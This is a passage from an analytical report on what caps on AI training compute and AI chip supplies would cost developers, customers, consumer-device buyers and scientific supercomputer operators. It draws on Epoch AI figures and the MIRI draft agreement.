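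The count of 33 models above 10^25 also comes from Epoch AI, whose researchers searched recent releases, test leaderboards and the most-downloaded open models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them, and the nine other developers include the Saudi oil company Aramco, the French start-up Mistral and China's Huawei. Another 22 models might belong on the list. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, whose figure Epoch AI calls speculative, have estimates above 10^26. More may exceed that level, because several of the newest models on the list have no numerical estimate.

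Scher and colleagues' range of 50 to 100 models above 10^24 is probably a little low. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts at least 324 models above 10^23, and Epoch AI lists 33 above 10^25. If the count falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, about 100 models exceeded 10^24. A cap at 10^24 would also cover DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are not on the list of 33 and whose free models many smaller companies use.

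These counts are more than a year old, and the totals have certainly risen since. The forecasts in the table are medians from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which extrapolates growth in training computation. Its 90 per cent range for models above 10^26 at the end of 2026 is 12 to 38. Epoch AI, counting only models that are notable in some way, projected about 30 by the same date, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. The European Union's AI Act adds duties for developers at that level, and the European Commission had not committed to raising the threshold.

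A cap that exempts existing models stops only new ones, so the yearly additions matter more than the totals. Between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027, the median forecasts rise by roughly 40 models above 10^25 FLOP, 23 above 10^26 and 8 above 10^27. The number above 10^27 grows fastest, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that it will reach 27 by the end of 2028.

The date when a high cap would start to restrict developers is less certain than these forecasts suggest. The computation used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate a cap at twice the largest run would start to restrict developers after about five months. But growth has not been steady. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI considers this an exception and expects larger runs to return as companies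 install more chips. A cap at 10^27 would have cost developers almost nothing in 2025 but could cost them a great deal by 2028.

### What a developer loses

The rental figures in the table are money that a capped developer saves. What it loses is the profit that the larger model would have earned. Let R be the extra revenue from the larger model, compared with the best model the cap allows. Let s be the share of revenue that goes on computing to serve customers, and T the cost of developing the larger model. The developer's loss is then

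L = (1 − s)·R − T

Anthropic's figures for 2025 imply that s is about 0.6. Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $132 million and the experiments behind it cost twice as much, so that T is about $400 million. L is then positive only if R exceeds about $1 billion. A developer that expected less would have no commercial reason to train the model, so the runs a cap stops are the ones that looked most profitable. If the developer carries out most of the experiments anyway, the cap saves it less than T, so it loses more.

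One year's accounts are a misleading guide to what a cap would cost a developer. Anthropic projected a loss of $5.2 billion for 2025 on revenue of about $4.5 billion, according to unaudited figures that Epoch AI collected from the press. Without the $4.1 billion it spent on training, the loss would have been about $1.1 billion. A cap could therefore leave a company in Anthropic's position better off in the short run, but its investors were paying for the prospect of far more revenue from later models, and a cap would take away part of that.

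The training budget was also much larger than the cost of any single run. At $2.35 per H100-hour, $4.1 billion would pay for about 31 runs of 10^26 FLOP. This comparison is rough because Anthropic also uses other chips at other prices. A cap on single runs would let a developer spend most of such a budget on experiments and smaller models.

By late 2026 much more money was at stake. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, about nine times its revenue for all of 2025. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before. Companies make these commitments because they expect revenue to keep growing quickly. If customers lost interest because the models had stopped improving,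 revenue would fall short of expectations and the companies would still have to pay for the computing.

### Idle clusters and the lead over rivals

A developer under a cap could use its training chips for something else or rent them to others. It would have found tenants quickly in 2026, when customers who had secured chips on demand were keeping them even after prices rose, according to SemiAnalysis. A cluster of 100,000 H100s brings in about $170 million a month at the contract price, and the owner would lose all of it if the chips stood idle. If many developers released chips at once and rents fell by 7 per cent, roughly the effect estimated earlier for a cap that stopped every final run, an owner renting out the cluster would lose about $12 million a month.

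Epoch AI reports that even without a cap, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has changed its business model to rent part of its computing capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. Its Colossus 2 site is the largest known AI data centre, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At half its rated speed, it could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 16 days.

A cap would still waste some of the money spent on such a site. Owners pay for very fast connections between chips so that tens of thousands can work on one model, but serving customers doesn't require connections nearly that fast. A low cap would therefore reduce the value of the largest clusters more than that of ordinary ones.

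A cap would also make it easier for rivals to catch up. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the largest legal run would cost a competitor $13 million. Epoch AI found that open models small enough for a personal computer were less than a year behind the frontier, and inferred that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of ability. Prices would then fall towards the cost of serving customers. Most of the profit that the leading companies lost would go to their customers, so this part of the cost is largely a transfer. The transfer could be large, given the 87 per cent discount on comparable open-source models.

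If a cap applies only to single runs, the company with the most chips would probably keep at least some of its lead, because it could run the most experiments and find better training recipes for a model of the permitted size. Epoch AI points out that smaller developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai have still had to pay for their own experiments despite copying published methods. Richer companies can also copy from poorer ones.

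Grok 4 shows how much training methods matter. xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not judge it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Some observers suspect that it lacked improvements other companies had found. A cap on single runs would therefore probably shrink a leading company's advantage over rivals less than a cap on each company's total computation would.

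### What customers would miss

Customers would keep the models they already have but miss out on some future improvements. How much they would lose depends on how much future improvement would have come from larger training runs.

By a rough calculation, if training runs were capped at the current frontier, an improvement that used to take one year would take about two and a half. The largest runs are growing about fivefold a year and methods are improving about threefold, which together is equivalent to making runs 15 times larger each year. A cap would leave only the threefold gain from methods. If ability rises by an equal step with each doubling of this equivalent size, capped models would improve at log 3 / log 15, or about 41 per cent, of the old rate.

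A cap below the frontier adds a delay, because new models must first catch up with old ones. Grok-3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match Grok-3 after about 1.4 years under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, 3.5 years under 10^25 and 5.6 years under 10^24. During that time, customers who wanted the best model would keep using an old one.

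These delays are probably overestimates, because the largest run does not always produce the best model. Scher and colleagues note that several models close to the frontier were trained with only a few times 10^24 FLOP, including DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. By the same arithmetic, a new model under the lowest cap could match gpt-oss-120B in about a year and a half.

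Much of the recent progress has also come from reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. Since OpenAI introduced the first of them in September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's index of AI ability has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models that do not reason this way. Part of that gain comes from extra training, which would count towards a cap, but the longer thinking before each answer is inference and would not count.

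Customers would also continue to benefit from cheaper service. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The difference reflects faster memory and better ways of running models, which a training cap would not restrict. Companies could also improve the software around a model, for example by connecting it to a search engine or a firm's own records, to make up for an old model's ignorance of recent events. Developers could add only a modest amount of knowledge by training, because the MIRI draft limits further training of each existing model to 10^23 FLOP, or about $130,000 of chip time.

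Purchases on OpenRouter are mixed evidence of how much people would pay for the models that a cap would prevent. Many customers there moved to better models as prices fell, which suggests that they value quality. But most still chose models well below the best available, so the best was evidently not worth its price to them.

Customers who don't use the best models would feel the loss later. Cheap models can often do within a year or so what only the most expensive models can do today, and a cap would interrupt the supply of new abilities in the most expensive models. An accountant who uses a cheap model would notice little in the first year, but would go without the better cheap model that should have arrived in the second or third. Programmers who run the strongest coding agents would notice almost at once. Some of their employers would pay well for the missing improvement, and their demand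 makes R large in the formula for the developer's loss.

### Whether better methods would keep coming

The calculation above assumes that methods keep improving threefold a year under the cap. Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a cap might slow that progress too. Barnett (2025) tried to estimate the size of this effect in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft agreement.

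He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their earlier versions. For each one, he used the original research paper to estimate the total FLOP of all its experiments and the combined speed of the chips the researchers used. The two can differ widely. The experiments for ZeRO, a method for spreading the training of one model over many chips, required a negligible number of operations but hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and a short test is enough to show that they work.

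Many of the rest were cheap. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which would cost around $50 on rented H100s in 2026. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of seven, or about two years of ordinary progress.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap in his study limits the total computation that a person or company may use in a period, for instance 10^21 FLOP a month. A hardware cap limits the speed of the chips each may own and use. He tested a very strict version of each, with the FLOP cap set at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 and the hardware cap at eight H100s. Either cap would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.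 Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

Most proposals would cap each training run separately and let researchers carry out as many small runs as they like. This is looser than Barnett's cap, so his conclusion should hold more strongly here. The hardware result is also relevant to limits on chip stocks, because a ceiling that left every research group with a few servers would not stop many of these discoveries either.

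Barnett's figures cover only the experiments that researchers published. They leave out the failures that came before and usually the later tests of whether an idea still works in a much larger model. Companies do a lot of that testing, which Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, described in an interview quoted by Transformer as essential before a long and expensive run. The study also leaves out post-training and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and it counts a minor adjustment the same as the transformer. But Barnett notes that researchers with fewer chips would probably design experiments that use less computation, so the figures may also overstate how much they needed.

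The computation used in experiments to develop each new method has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that needed almost none. If that growth continues to 2028, half of the new methods will take more than 10^24 FLOP to develop, and Barnett thinks caps at that level could slow progress. But a cap on single runs would still let developers spread 10^24 FLOP over many experiments.

A training cap would therefore not freeze the quality of AI for long, which is mostly good for customers. But dangerous abilities would also take less compute to reach, which works against the purpose of the cap. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research into better methods as well, and above 10^22 FLOP it allows only techniques on an approved list. If those rules worked, the factor of three would shrink towards one, and customers would be left with roughly the models they had at the start. They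 would lose far more under a low cap with research controls than under the same cap without them.

### Who pays for enforcement

A high cap on training runs would restrict only a few companies. Perhaps eight new models in 2027 would exceed 10^27 FLOP, and completing such a run within a year would require a cluster of about 64,000 H100s, which few organisations own.

A cluster of 64 H100s is enough to reach a training cap of 10^24 operations, which is why the MIRI draft covers every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. According to Scher and colleagues, three ordinary servers with eight H100s each in the same building would count, as would one of Nvidia's larger cabinet-sized systems. A cluster with 1,280 gigabytes of memory would also count, regardless of its computing power. Many universities, hospitals and medium-sized firms could own that much equipment without training a large language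 model.

The owners would have regular duties. Their government would need a register of each chip's location, type and serial number, updated at least every 90 days. Moving a chip, even within the country, would require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, and owners could not sell its parts without permission. The draft also asks governments to keep AI chips apart from other computers where possible. Scher and colleagues concede that, because many data centres hold both, separating them could be more trouble than monitoring mixed sites.

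Frontier developers use only a minority of the world's AI chips, so most of the monitored capacity would belong to or serve others. At $2.35 an hour each, renting the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation for a year would cost about $330 billion. If monitoring added 1 per cent to that, it would cost $3.3 billion a year, more than renting the chips for two training runs of 10^27 FLOP. The 1 per cent is an illustration, and inspecting a small cluster would probably cost more per chip than inspecting a large one.

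Legal duties that stop short of a cap also cost proportionally more for smaller training runs. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the testing and disclosure required by recent American AI safety bills would add about 1 per cent to training costs. The estimate draws on conversations with people at AI companies and compares about $25 million of testing with a next-generation model that costs tens of billions. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the same $25 million would be nearly twice the cost of renting the chips. The bills apply to the largest companies, which can spread the expense, but a rule that also covered start-ups would have to impose much lighter duties on them.

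The lower limit in the MIRI draft would affect university researchers more often than the cap itself. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $13,000 in chip rental, which many research groups can afford, and any larger run would need written approval from on-site inspectors. The inspectors could order changes, ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if the model's abilities worried them. Based on the counts above, more than 200 models published by mid-2025 probably used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and each may have taken several attempts that would also need approval. A group could not test a new technique at this scale unless the technique was already on the approved list.

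A low cap would affect start-ups differently depending on whether they train their own models. A company that builds products on other people's models would lose the prospect of better ones, but so would its rivals. A company that planned to spend $5 million training its own model would have to make it smaller. Thousands of people adapt and run the models that developers of open models publish, so a ban on the next DeepSeek or Qwen model would affect them as well as its developer.

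Part of the monitoring burden could ease over time. Scher and colleagues expect chip makers would need two to five years to develop security features that let inspectors check chips remotely. Until then, inspectors would need physical access. Chips with these features might not have to move into declared data centres.

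## Phones, computers and game consoles

A limit on AI chips can affect consumers in two ways. Regulators may define an AI chip so broadly that the rule covers devices people own, or the limit may change the supply of memory and factory capacity that AI chips share with phones, computers and consoles. This change could help consumers, because making fewer AI chips would leave more memory for other products.

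### Which chips the rule counts

The narrowest limit would cover only chips sold for data centres, which no phone or console contains. A performance threshold would cover every chip above a certain speed, whoever buys it, and would first affect the most powerful gaming cards (GPUs that plug into a personal computer). A limit on all advanced manufacturing would affect almost everyone. The MIRI draft counts any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process as advanced. Factories began using the 28-nanometre process around 2011, so the definition includes the main processor of practically every phone, laptop and console on sale.

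US export controls depend on both a chip's performance and its intended use. Performance is measured as total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100 scores 989 × 16, or 15,824. The threshold for a single chip is 4,800, and Nvidia's RTX 4090, its fastest gaming card when the United States tightened the rules in October 2023, scores about 5,285. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the US think tank IAPS, explains that selling such cards to China requires a licence, but that they qualify for an exception, at officials' discretion, because they are not "designed or marketed for use in data centers". Nvidia still made a version for China that scores about 4,700, which reduced the card's AI speed by about a tenth for Chinese gamers and did not affect gamers elsewhere.

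Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite the US definition as evidence that governments can write a workable one. They judge that it covered the right chips, because Chinese buyers had to switch from legal workarounds to smuggling.

The MIRI draft applies its main test to groups of chips. Its speed threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, which is a TPP of 253,184, or about 53 times the US threshold for one chip. Its memory threshold is 1,280 gigabytes (GB). The table shows how many devices it would take to cross each threshold, based on manufacturers' specifications.

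| Device | TPP | Memory | Number needed to cross the speed line | Number needed to cross the memory line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 17 | 17 |
| RTX PRO 6000, workstation card | about 8,000 | 96 GB | 32 | 14 |
| RTX 5090, top gaming card of 2025 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 38 | 41 |
| RTX 4090, top gaming card of 2022 | 5,285 | 24 GB | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 4070, mid-range gaming card | 1,866 | 12 GB | 136 | 107 |
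| PlayStation 5 | about 330 | 16 GB | about 770 | 81 |

Almost nobody has 38 top gaming cards at home. Businesses could cross the threshold more easily, because the draft counts chips in the same place even if they aren't connected. On a literal reading, it covers a gaming café with 50 powerful computers or a small animation studio with 14 workstation cards. It would also cover 81 consoles if regulators decided that consoles can usefully run or train AI. The draft leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an unwritten annex, so these cases show where it would need exemptions.

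Governments would also have to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. An order for three RTX 4090s is just over that amount, and an order for a single card is under it.

### Comparing an H100 with a laptop or a gaming card

People who disagree about how much chip limits would hurt consumers often compare the H100 with different hardware. Some supporters of limits compare it with an ordinary home computer's processor and find it tens to thousands of times better at AI work. Critics reply that gaming cards are the right comparison, because a limit would affect them before other consumer hardware. By the ratings above, the H100 is only two to three times as fast as a top gaming card.

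Most households own phones and laptops, which fall far below any threshold that governments have used or MIRI has proposed. Gamers, film editors and people who run AI models at home own hardware much closer to those thresholds. A ban on the fastest gaming cards would be a real loss for them, but a much smaller one than a ban on laptops.

The gap in training speed between gaming cards and data-centre chips may also widen. IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. Manufacturers have been improving data-centre chips faster, and they have a commercial reason to make gaming cards worse at AI, since companies that could use cheap gaming cards would not buy expensive data-centre chips.

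### Gaming cards as substitutes

Exempting gaming cards would protect gamers from the rule, but they could still face higher prices. IAPS estimates that the best gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so gaming cards with the same theoretical performance would cost between $83,000 and $167,000. Nvidia's software licence forbids using gaming cards in data centres, and the cards are awkward to connect in large numbers. If a ceiling made data-centre chips scarce, more companies would buy gaming cards despite the inconvenience.

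Export controls have already had this effect on a small scale. According to press reports that IAPS collected, Chinese workshops were refitting gaming cards with more memory or new casings for AI work, and resellers were stockpiling them. IAPS thought a determined Chinese effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Buying on that scale would probably raise prices for gamers.

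Aarne and Petrie think an international agreement could probably exempt consumer graphics cards. Governments and large companies would struggle to buy them in bulk without anyone noticing, and inspectors could check a random sample of distributors' sales. Restricting new cards would also do little about the many that people already own. They conclude that the benefits of restricting consumer cards would probably not justify the administrative costs and the harm to trade.

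### Wafers, packaging and memory

AI chips and consumer chips are made from the same kind of silicon wafer, often by the same company. TSMC makes most AI chips with versions of its five-nanometre process, which it also uses for phone and computer processors. A 30-centimetre wafer holds roughly 60 H100 processors or 600 phone processors. If a limit stopped production of some AI chips, TSMC could offer the freed capacity to other customers.

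Packaging is the step that connects a processor to its memory and to the rest of the device. AI chips need an advanced form of it to connect the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Most phones and consoles don't use this form, so spare advanced packaging capacity would be of little use in making them.

Memory is the closest link between AI chips and consumer devices. The three companies that make high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, also make most of the ordinary memory in phones and computers. Micron has told investors that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same number of bits, so each gigabyte that goes into an AI chip displaces about three that could have gone into consumer devices.

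Scher and colleagues claim that monitoring the production of AI chips would have "relatively small spillover effects". They acknowledge that some of the same processes make smartphone chips, but inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices (the grids of numbers in a model). Their draft agreement would leave trade in other advanced chips between member countries unrestricted. The claim is plausible for monitoring, but it doesn't cover how capping production would affect consumer prices, which would depend heavily on the memory supply that AI chips share with consumer devices.

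People in countries outside the agreement could fare much worse. Members could not sell those countries any advanced chips, even ones unrelated to AI, without authorisation from the technical body. Since "advanced" includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, a country that refused to join could have trouble supplying its consumers. Scher and colleagues want access to chips to be a reason for countries to join.

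### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

The memory shortage that began in late 2025 is the best available evidence of how AI chips affect consumer devices. Data-centre operators wanted far more memory, and producers shifted capacity towards them. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. That month it also told investors that it expected supply to stay tight beyond 2026. New memory factories take years to build, so producers could not quickly make enough for both data centres and consumer devices.

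Raspberry Pi, a British company that makes small, cheap computers, raised the price of its 16 GB model from $120 to $145 in December 2025 and to $205 two months later, citing higher memory costs. The total rise of $85 is about $5.30 per gigabyte. At that rate, memory would cost $64 more for a phone with 12 GB and $85 more for a laptop or console with 16 GB. Large manufacturers buy on long contracts, so their memory costs probably rose less, at least at first.

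Makers of phones and laptops can respond to higher memory prices by fitting less memory. Console makers have less choice because developers write games for a fixed amount of memory, so they have to raise prices or accept a smaller profit on each console. Price increases are proportionally largest for cheap devices. An extra $40 for 8 GB of memory adds 20 per cent to the price of a $200 phone but only 4 per cent to that of a $1,000 one.

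AI demand was one of several causes of the memory shortage. Memory producers had cut output after prices collapsed in 2023, and they were also winding down production of an older type of memory that many cheap devices still used. Some buyers then stocked up because they expected prices to rise further. The shortage shows that AI demand can raise the price of a phone, but removing that demand might not reverse the whole increase.

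### How much a cap on AI chips could free

Nvidia's B200 has 192 GB of high-bandwidth memory. If each gigabyte takes as much wafer area as three gigabytes of ordinary memory, one B200 displaces 576 GB of ordinary memory, enough for 48 phones with 12 GB each. A cap that cut production by a million B200s would free enough wafers for the memory in 48 million phones, about 4 per cent of the roughly 1.2 billion sold each year.

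The same method gives a rough upper limit on how much memory limiting AI chips could free. Supplying all of the roughly 13 million H100-equivalents added in 2025 with B200s would have taken about 5.7 million chips. Making the memory for those chips would have displaced enough memory for about 275 million phones. Even stopping all AI chip production at the 2025 rate would therefore free less than a quarter of the memory that a year's phones need. This could still lower prices a lot during a shortage, when buyers are competing for the last few per cent of supply.

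The gain for consumers would probably be smaller and might not last. Producers would need time to move wafers back to ordinary memory. They could also cut output to protect their prices, as they did in 2023, or cancel factories planned for AI customers. Under a ceiling counted in H100-equivalents, buyers would also favour AI chips with more memory, which would offset part of the saving. Freed wafers might not help gamers if AI companies bought the extra gaming cards.

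A cap on all advanced chips would have the opposite effect, and consumers could lose more than their share. An H100 sold for about $31,000 in 2025, so a full wafer of them was worth nearly $1.9 million. A wafer of 600 phone processors is worth $120,000, even at $200 each. The H100 price includes memory, packaging and a large profit, but the difference is so great that AI companies could outbid phone makers for almost any wafer. Under a cap on total wafers, manufacturers would make far fewer phones and laptops before the companies training the largest models gave up many chips. A government that chose a broad limit to prevent evasion would need a separate allocation for consumer devices.

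Some people would go further and close the most advanced part of the industry. Daily AI News' *Systematically Dismantle the AI Compute Supply Chain* argues that if the world reversed a decade of progress in AI hardware, consumers would mainly give up AI itself. A ten-year-old laptop can handle email and video, but people replace more than a billion phones a year, and many of the new ones depend on the factories that would close. Older factories already have other customers and could not take over that production quickly. The harm to consumers would come mostly from having fewer devices to buy, even if slower ones were good enough.

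### Whether better methods would bring home computers under control

A limit that spares home computers today might not do so for long. Scher and colleagues warn that if training methods keep improving threefold a year, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to do so.

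At half its rated speed, an RTX 4090 completes about 5 × 10^21 operations a year, so it would need around 190 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the card could train an equally capable model in one year after a little under five years of progress. It could train a model to match Grok-3 in one year after a little over ten years of progress.

These dates are too early because home hardware has too little memory. Common training methods need about 16 bytes for each parameter, so a 24 GB card can train a model of at most about 1.5 billion parameters, while the largest models have hundreds of billions. Someone at home would need a method that saved memory as well as computation. A sudden breakthrough could do both, but according to a reply quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, large jumps in design that work with far less than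 frontier computation are rare.

Developers could also train a model by linking many weak computers. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, describes in his newsletter *Import AI 398* Google DeepMind research that cut the bandwidth needed for training across separate sites by a factor of about a hundred. He points out that such methods undermine the assumption that governments need to watch only large data centres. But the research concerns groups of data centres, and home internet connections are much slower. Aarne and Petrie think it will probably never be feasible to train a model that is very powerful for its time across many home computers.

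Aarne and Petrie disagree with MIRI mainly about what a limit has to achieve. They would control the most powerful models at any given time, and they expect companies with more chips to stay ahead and help defend against weaker models. On that view, home computers can keep improving without becoming the main danger. MIRI wants to keep AI below a fixed level of ability, so it has to worry about home computers as methods improve.

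### What Plan A proposes for home electronics

Plan A does not restrict phones and computers, because no government could secretly link enough of them to train a frontier model. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives the plan's estimate that one such training run would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world today. The largest successful training run across scattered sites had reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used data-centre chips.

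This exemption would end if production reached about twice its current level, which would happen in the mid-2030s without an AI-driven boom. As production approached that level, governments could introduce tradable permits, require chips that cannot train AI, or do both and exempt the redesigned chips from the cap. Buyers would in effect pay a tax, but they would not need a licence for a phone or laptop.

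The trigger seems poorly matched to the risk, because doubling production would not make it much easier to hide a network of several hundred million devices. Better methods would matter far more. If they improved threefold a year for three years, the share of devices needed for today's frontier model would fall from 5–10 per cent to about 0.2–0.4 per cent. Governments might therefore want to act long before production doubled if they cared about a fixed level of ability, but might never need to if they cared only about the frontier.

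Redesigned chips would also have drawbacks. Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that AI and graphics rely on much the same mathematics, and that a lock on their own computers would be worse than a higher price. One feared being unable to buy cheap old server hardware to run at home. The MIRI draft could shrink that second-hand market, because data centres would need approval to transfer their old AI chips. Another reader had looked into renting out an RTX 4070 for AI training and found it would earn only a few dollars a month, which suggests ordinary gaming computers are not yet worth controlling.

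Similar locks are already common. The essay Keep the Future Human points out that most modern phones have hardware that accepts only approved operating systems. Consoles also restrict which programs their owners can run. Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on general-purpose chips or fast networking, which would encourage manufacturers to sell more restricted devices without banning the others.

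Blocking one kind of calculation on an otherwise open computer is harder. In 2021, Nvidia began selling gaming cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, but within about a year programmers found a way to restore full speed. A lock against AI training would face the same kind of attack. It might also slow features gamers want, since many games now use a card's AI circuits to sharpen the picture.

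### Why a training cap hardly affects devices

A training cap would barely affect consumer devices. Phones and laptops mostly run finished models, and the little training people do at home is far below any proposed cap. An RTX 4090 graphics card would need nearly two years of continuous work to reach 10^22 FLOP, the lowest level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. A hobbyist could adapt an existing model to a new task with far less computation.

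A training cap could affect memory prices only if developers responded by ordering fewer chips. The effect would probably be much smaller than that of a limit on chip production.

Consumers would mainly notice slower improvement in their devices' AI features. This effect would be small at first, because phones need small models. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data. A phone-sized model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would therefore take about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of the lowest proposed cap. Its developer would still need approval under the MIRI draft. However, developers often improve small models by training them on the answers of much larger ones, so a lack of better large models would eventually slow the improvement of phone assistants.

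## Scientific supercomputers and national compute plans

Weather services, universities and weapons laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, which link many processors to work on one calculation, such as next week's weather forecast. Most of these machines now use the same kinds of chip that train AI models. Laboratories adopted these chips, called GPUs, because they do more arithmetic per watt than ordinary processors. A limit on AI chips can therefore affect public science, as well as governments that are only now starting to buy such chips in bulk.

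### The machines and their uses

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has 44,544 of AMD's MI300A chips, according to the lab's *Reference Systems*. Each chip combines a GPU with an ordinary processor. The machine's main purpose is to simulate nuclear weapons. The United States stopped underground explosive tests in 1992, and the Department of Energy's *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan* traces the machine back to the simulation programme that followed. El Capitan also models earthquakes and tsunamis, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025) reports that AI will be part of its work.

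The JUPITER supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, has 23,536 Nvidia GPUs, according to the engineer Glenn Lockwood. It should improve predictions of heavy rain and severe thunderstorms, according to Helmholtz's *JUPITER is Europe's fastest supercomputer*. Climate researchers were among its first users, and one project simulates the global climate at one-kilometre resolution. Researchers use Frontier, in Tennessee, which has about 38,000 AMD chips, for a lot of materials and energy research. Alps, in Switzerland, has about 10,800 Nvidia chips and runs the national weather forecast.

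El Capitan's MI300A chips are each rated at about 981 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against 989 trillion for an H100, so together they are equivalent to about 44,000 H100s. JUPITER's GPUs have the same rated speed as an H100, so it has about 23,500 H100-equivalents. As a check, a presentation at ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, gives JUPITER's 8-bit speed as 40 exaFLOP/s (40 × 10^18 operations per second), or about 20,000 H100-equivalents.

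The El Capitan supercomputer has about 0.3 per cent of the AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025, and xAI's commercial Colossus 2 site is 34 times its size. But at half its rated speed, El Capitan could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in under 13 hours, and JUPITER could do it in a day. Inspectors enforcing a low training cap would therefore have to monitor both machines.

Researchers who count AI hardware already include scientific machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) classifies chips by features such as low-precision arithmetic, circuits for multiplying matrices and fast memory, regardless of what the owner uses them for. It also leaves out any system with less than 1 per cent of the performance of the leading one. With Colossus 2 as the leader, that threshold is about 15,000 H100-equivalents, so JUPITER is above it and Alps is below.

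The fastest machine is an exception. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes a system in Shenzhen that took first place in the twice-yearly world ranking using only ordinary processors designed in China. It is about 15 per cent less energy-efficient than El Capitan but beats it on a second test that more closely resembles real scientific work. A country cut off from AI chips could evidently still run simulations on the largest scale if it could make or buy enough advanced processors.

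### What the MIRI draft requires of supercomputers

The MIRI draft agreement lists "every supercomputer" among its examples of a covered chip cluster. El Capitan is about 2,800 times the minimum size for a covered cluster. As with other covered clusters, the owner could keep running the machine, but its government would have to declare it and accept monitoring. Scher and colleagues suggest resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared calculations to verify the declaration. Inspectors might also need to be able to reach the site from an international airport within 12 hours.

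These duties would be a nuisance for a climate centre but much more serious for a weapons laboratory, because foreign inspectors can't repeat a calculation without the program and its data. The draft therefore allows sensitive sites to use more automated checks and give foreigners less physical access. For El Capitan, this could conflict with the rule that operators must switch off chips whose use inspectors can't establish, and the draft leaves the details to negotiation.

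The United States and China would each have a veto over the technical body, so each could protect its own weapons computers. Britain and France also rely on simulation to maintain their warheads, but neither would have a veto unless the two founders admitted it to the Executive Council.

Looser rules would affect scientific supercomputers differently. The 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked, required reporting for clusters above 10^20 operations per second. El Capitan's 16-bit rating is 4.4 × 10^19, less than half that threshold. But one published proposal sets a speed ceiling of 10^19, which both El Capitan and JUPITER exceed. Unless it exempted scientific machines, that proposal would restrict them more than the MIRI draft, which does not limit the size of a monitored site.

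### Whether precision can separate simulation from AI

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends excluding non-AI computing from any controls. It estimates that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips produced in 2022, so the rule would be easy to apply to most hardware. It would be harder to apply to supercomputers, where the same chips do both AI and non-AI work.

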